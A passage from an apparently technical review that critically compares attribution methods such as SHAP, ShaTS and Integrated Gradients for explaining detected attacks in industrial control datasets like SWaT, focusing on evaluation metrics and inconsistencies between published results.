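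SHAP uses reference readings to fill in every missing value. About 60 of the 500 reference windows that Franco de la Peña and colleagues used came from attacks, so SHAP sometimes replaced one abnormal reading with another.

Judging by the reported speeds, the SHAP calculations must have been very different. KernelSHAP took 18.7 seconds per SWaT window in Mishra and colleagues' test, while Homaei and colleagues report 23.7 milliseconds for SHAP, almost 800 times faster. Different hardware is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Homaei and colleagues may have used a faster form of SHAP, far fewer feature subsets or a much shorter window.

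It is also unclear how much time Mishra and colleagues' 50-step window covers. They list 49,500 time steps for SWaT, the same number that Han and colleagues had after keeping one reading in ten. If Mishra and colleagues reduced the data the same way, their window covers more than eight minutes, compared with ten seconds in Franco de la Peña and colleagues' test. Window length also matters for conditional attribution, whose top-3 score with the VAE fell from 59.2% with five steps to 28.7% with 500.

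**Windows or whole attacks.** Mishra and colleagues define their score as an average over anomalous windows, but their main result equals the average of one score per attack. They don't explain how they combine an attack's windows into one ranking. Their second measure shows that the choice can completely change individual results. It is the harmonic mean of how early a manipulated variable first enters the top three and how much of the attack it spends there.

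In attack 1, conditional attribution gets full credit for finding the valve MV101, but the second score is only 0.104. If both parts have equal weight, MV101 was in the top three for about 5% to 10% of the attack. In attack 36, the method gets no credit for the level sensor LIT101, although the second score of 0.716 means that LIT101 was in the top three for at least 56% of the attack. The method would have helped an operator watching the screen more in attack 36, even though that attack counts as a failure.

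Some attacks manipulate several variables, and a method that finds only some of them gets partial credit. If one manipulated variable in the top three were enough for full credit, conditional attribution would score 61.1% instead of 53.7%, and ShaTS would score 71.4% in its own test instead of 57.9%. KernelSHAP would rise from 5.5% to at most 17%. Its current score equals about two fully solved attacks out of 36, so even if each hit earned only a third of the credit for an attack, it could have hit at most six.

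The disagreement over whether attack 1 targeted MV101 or LIT101 could also change SHAP's score. In the ShaTS test, SHAP's top three for this attack were FIT101, LIT101 and AIT201, which would count as a success only if LIT101 is the labelled target.

In the published table, ShaTS ranks an attacked component first in 13 attacks and KernelSHAP does so in 5, but the text gives totals of 14 and 6. Both methods ranked the backup pump P102 first in attacks 26 and 30, where the table lists its neighbour P101 among the targets but not P102. Counting P102 as correct in one of these attacks would give the totals in the text.

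The detector, the short window and the restriction to detected attacks could plausibly account for much of the difference between 5.5% and 32.5%, but no known difference explains the further rise to 68.7%. Until Homaei and colleagues publish their settings for SHAP, their SHAP score isn't a reliable estimate of how the method performs on SWaT.

### Other comparisons and their measures

The results of older comparisons also depend on what the researchers counted as a correct explanation. In *A general-purpose method for applying Explainable AI for Anomaly Detection*, Sipple and Youssef (2022) compared Integrated Gradients with SHAP and LIME on two datasets, one from an office ventilation controller with a failed temperature sensor and one from an aircraft engine with a fuel-pressure failure. For each anomaly, they used the nearest of a set of typical normal readings as the baseline. They report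 that Integrated Gradients had significantly lower attribution errors than the alternatives.

Expert technicians marked the variables that help to diagnose each fault. If they marked one variable, the correct attribution was 1 for that variable and 0 for the rest. The attribution error is the average absolute difference between a method's attributions and the correct ones. A variable that helps with diagnosis may be a symptom, so a low error doesn't necessarily mean that a method found the root cause. Sipple and Youssef leave finding the root cause to the expert, who combines the explanation with knowledge of the system.

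Spread-out explanations also score worse on this measure, even if the ranking is right. The ventilation device has 12 variables. Suppose a method gives the correct one 30% of the blame, ranking it first, and spreads the other 70% over the remaining 11. Its error is (0.7 + 0.7)/12, or about 0.117. A method that assigned no blame to anything would have a lower error of 1/12, or about 0.083. The first method would score better on top-k accuracy.

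Avdalović and colleagues took another approach for SWaT and WADI. They objected that LIME, SHAP and LEMNA concentrate on individual variables and can miss how sensors and actuators act together. Their method fits a factorization machine, a model originally designed for recommendation systems, to the detector's output on slightly altered readings:

output = b + Σ wᵢxᵢ + Σ ⟨vᵢ, vⱼ⟩ xᵢxⱼ

The last sum covers all pairs of variables. Because 51 variables form 1,275 pairs, the model gives each variable a short list of numbers, v, and calculates a pair's weight from its two variables' lists instead of learning each pair's weight separately. A variable's final score combines its own weight with the weights of all its pairs. Avdalović and colleagues report an average improvement of about 20% over SHAP and LEMNA for attacks on several variables.

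A pair weight can show that a detector responds to a mismatch between a pump and a flow meter. But the weight is the same in both directions, so it can't show whether the pump disturbed the flow or the flow disturbed the pump.

### Judging explanations by eye

Some evidence for attribution methods is that their heat maps look right. Mishra and colleagues also applied conditional attribution to a working blast furnace with more than 100 sensors. Process engineers judged that the heat maps highlighted the correct groups of sensors in nearly all the anomalies they evaluated. Their judgment is worth more than a layperson's, but Mishra and colleagues don't report how many anomalies there were, how large the groups were, or whether the engineers named the cause before they saw the heat map. Someone who already knows the cause can easily find it among several highlighted sensors.

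A clean heat map can be especially misleading if it highlights the wrong sensor. Mishra and colleagues prefer similar normal windows to random ones because the heat maps are cleaner and highlight fewer sensors. In attack 19, ShaTS gave 91.7% of the importance to AIT504, which the attacker had manipulated. In attack 30, its heat map would look just as convincing, but it gave 91.6% to P102, which Franco de la Peña and colleagues don't list among the three targets.

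A single example is also weak evidence of how well a method works on average. In the same test, KernelSHAP ranked the manipulated pump first in attack 2 but a working flow meter first in attack 1. A paper that showed only one of these attacks could present SHAP as a success or a failure, depending on which one it showed.
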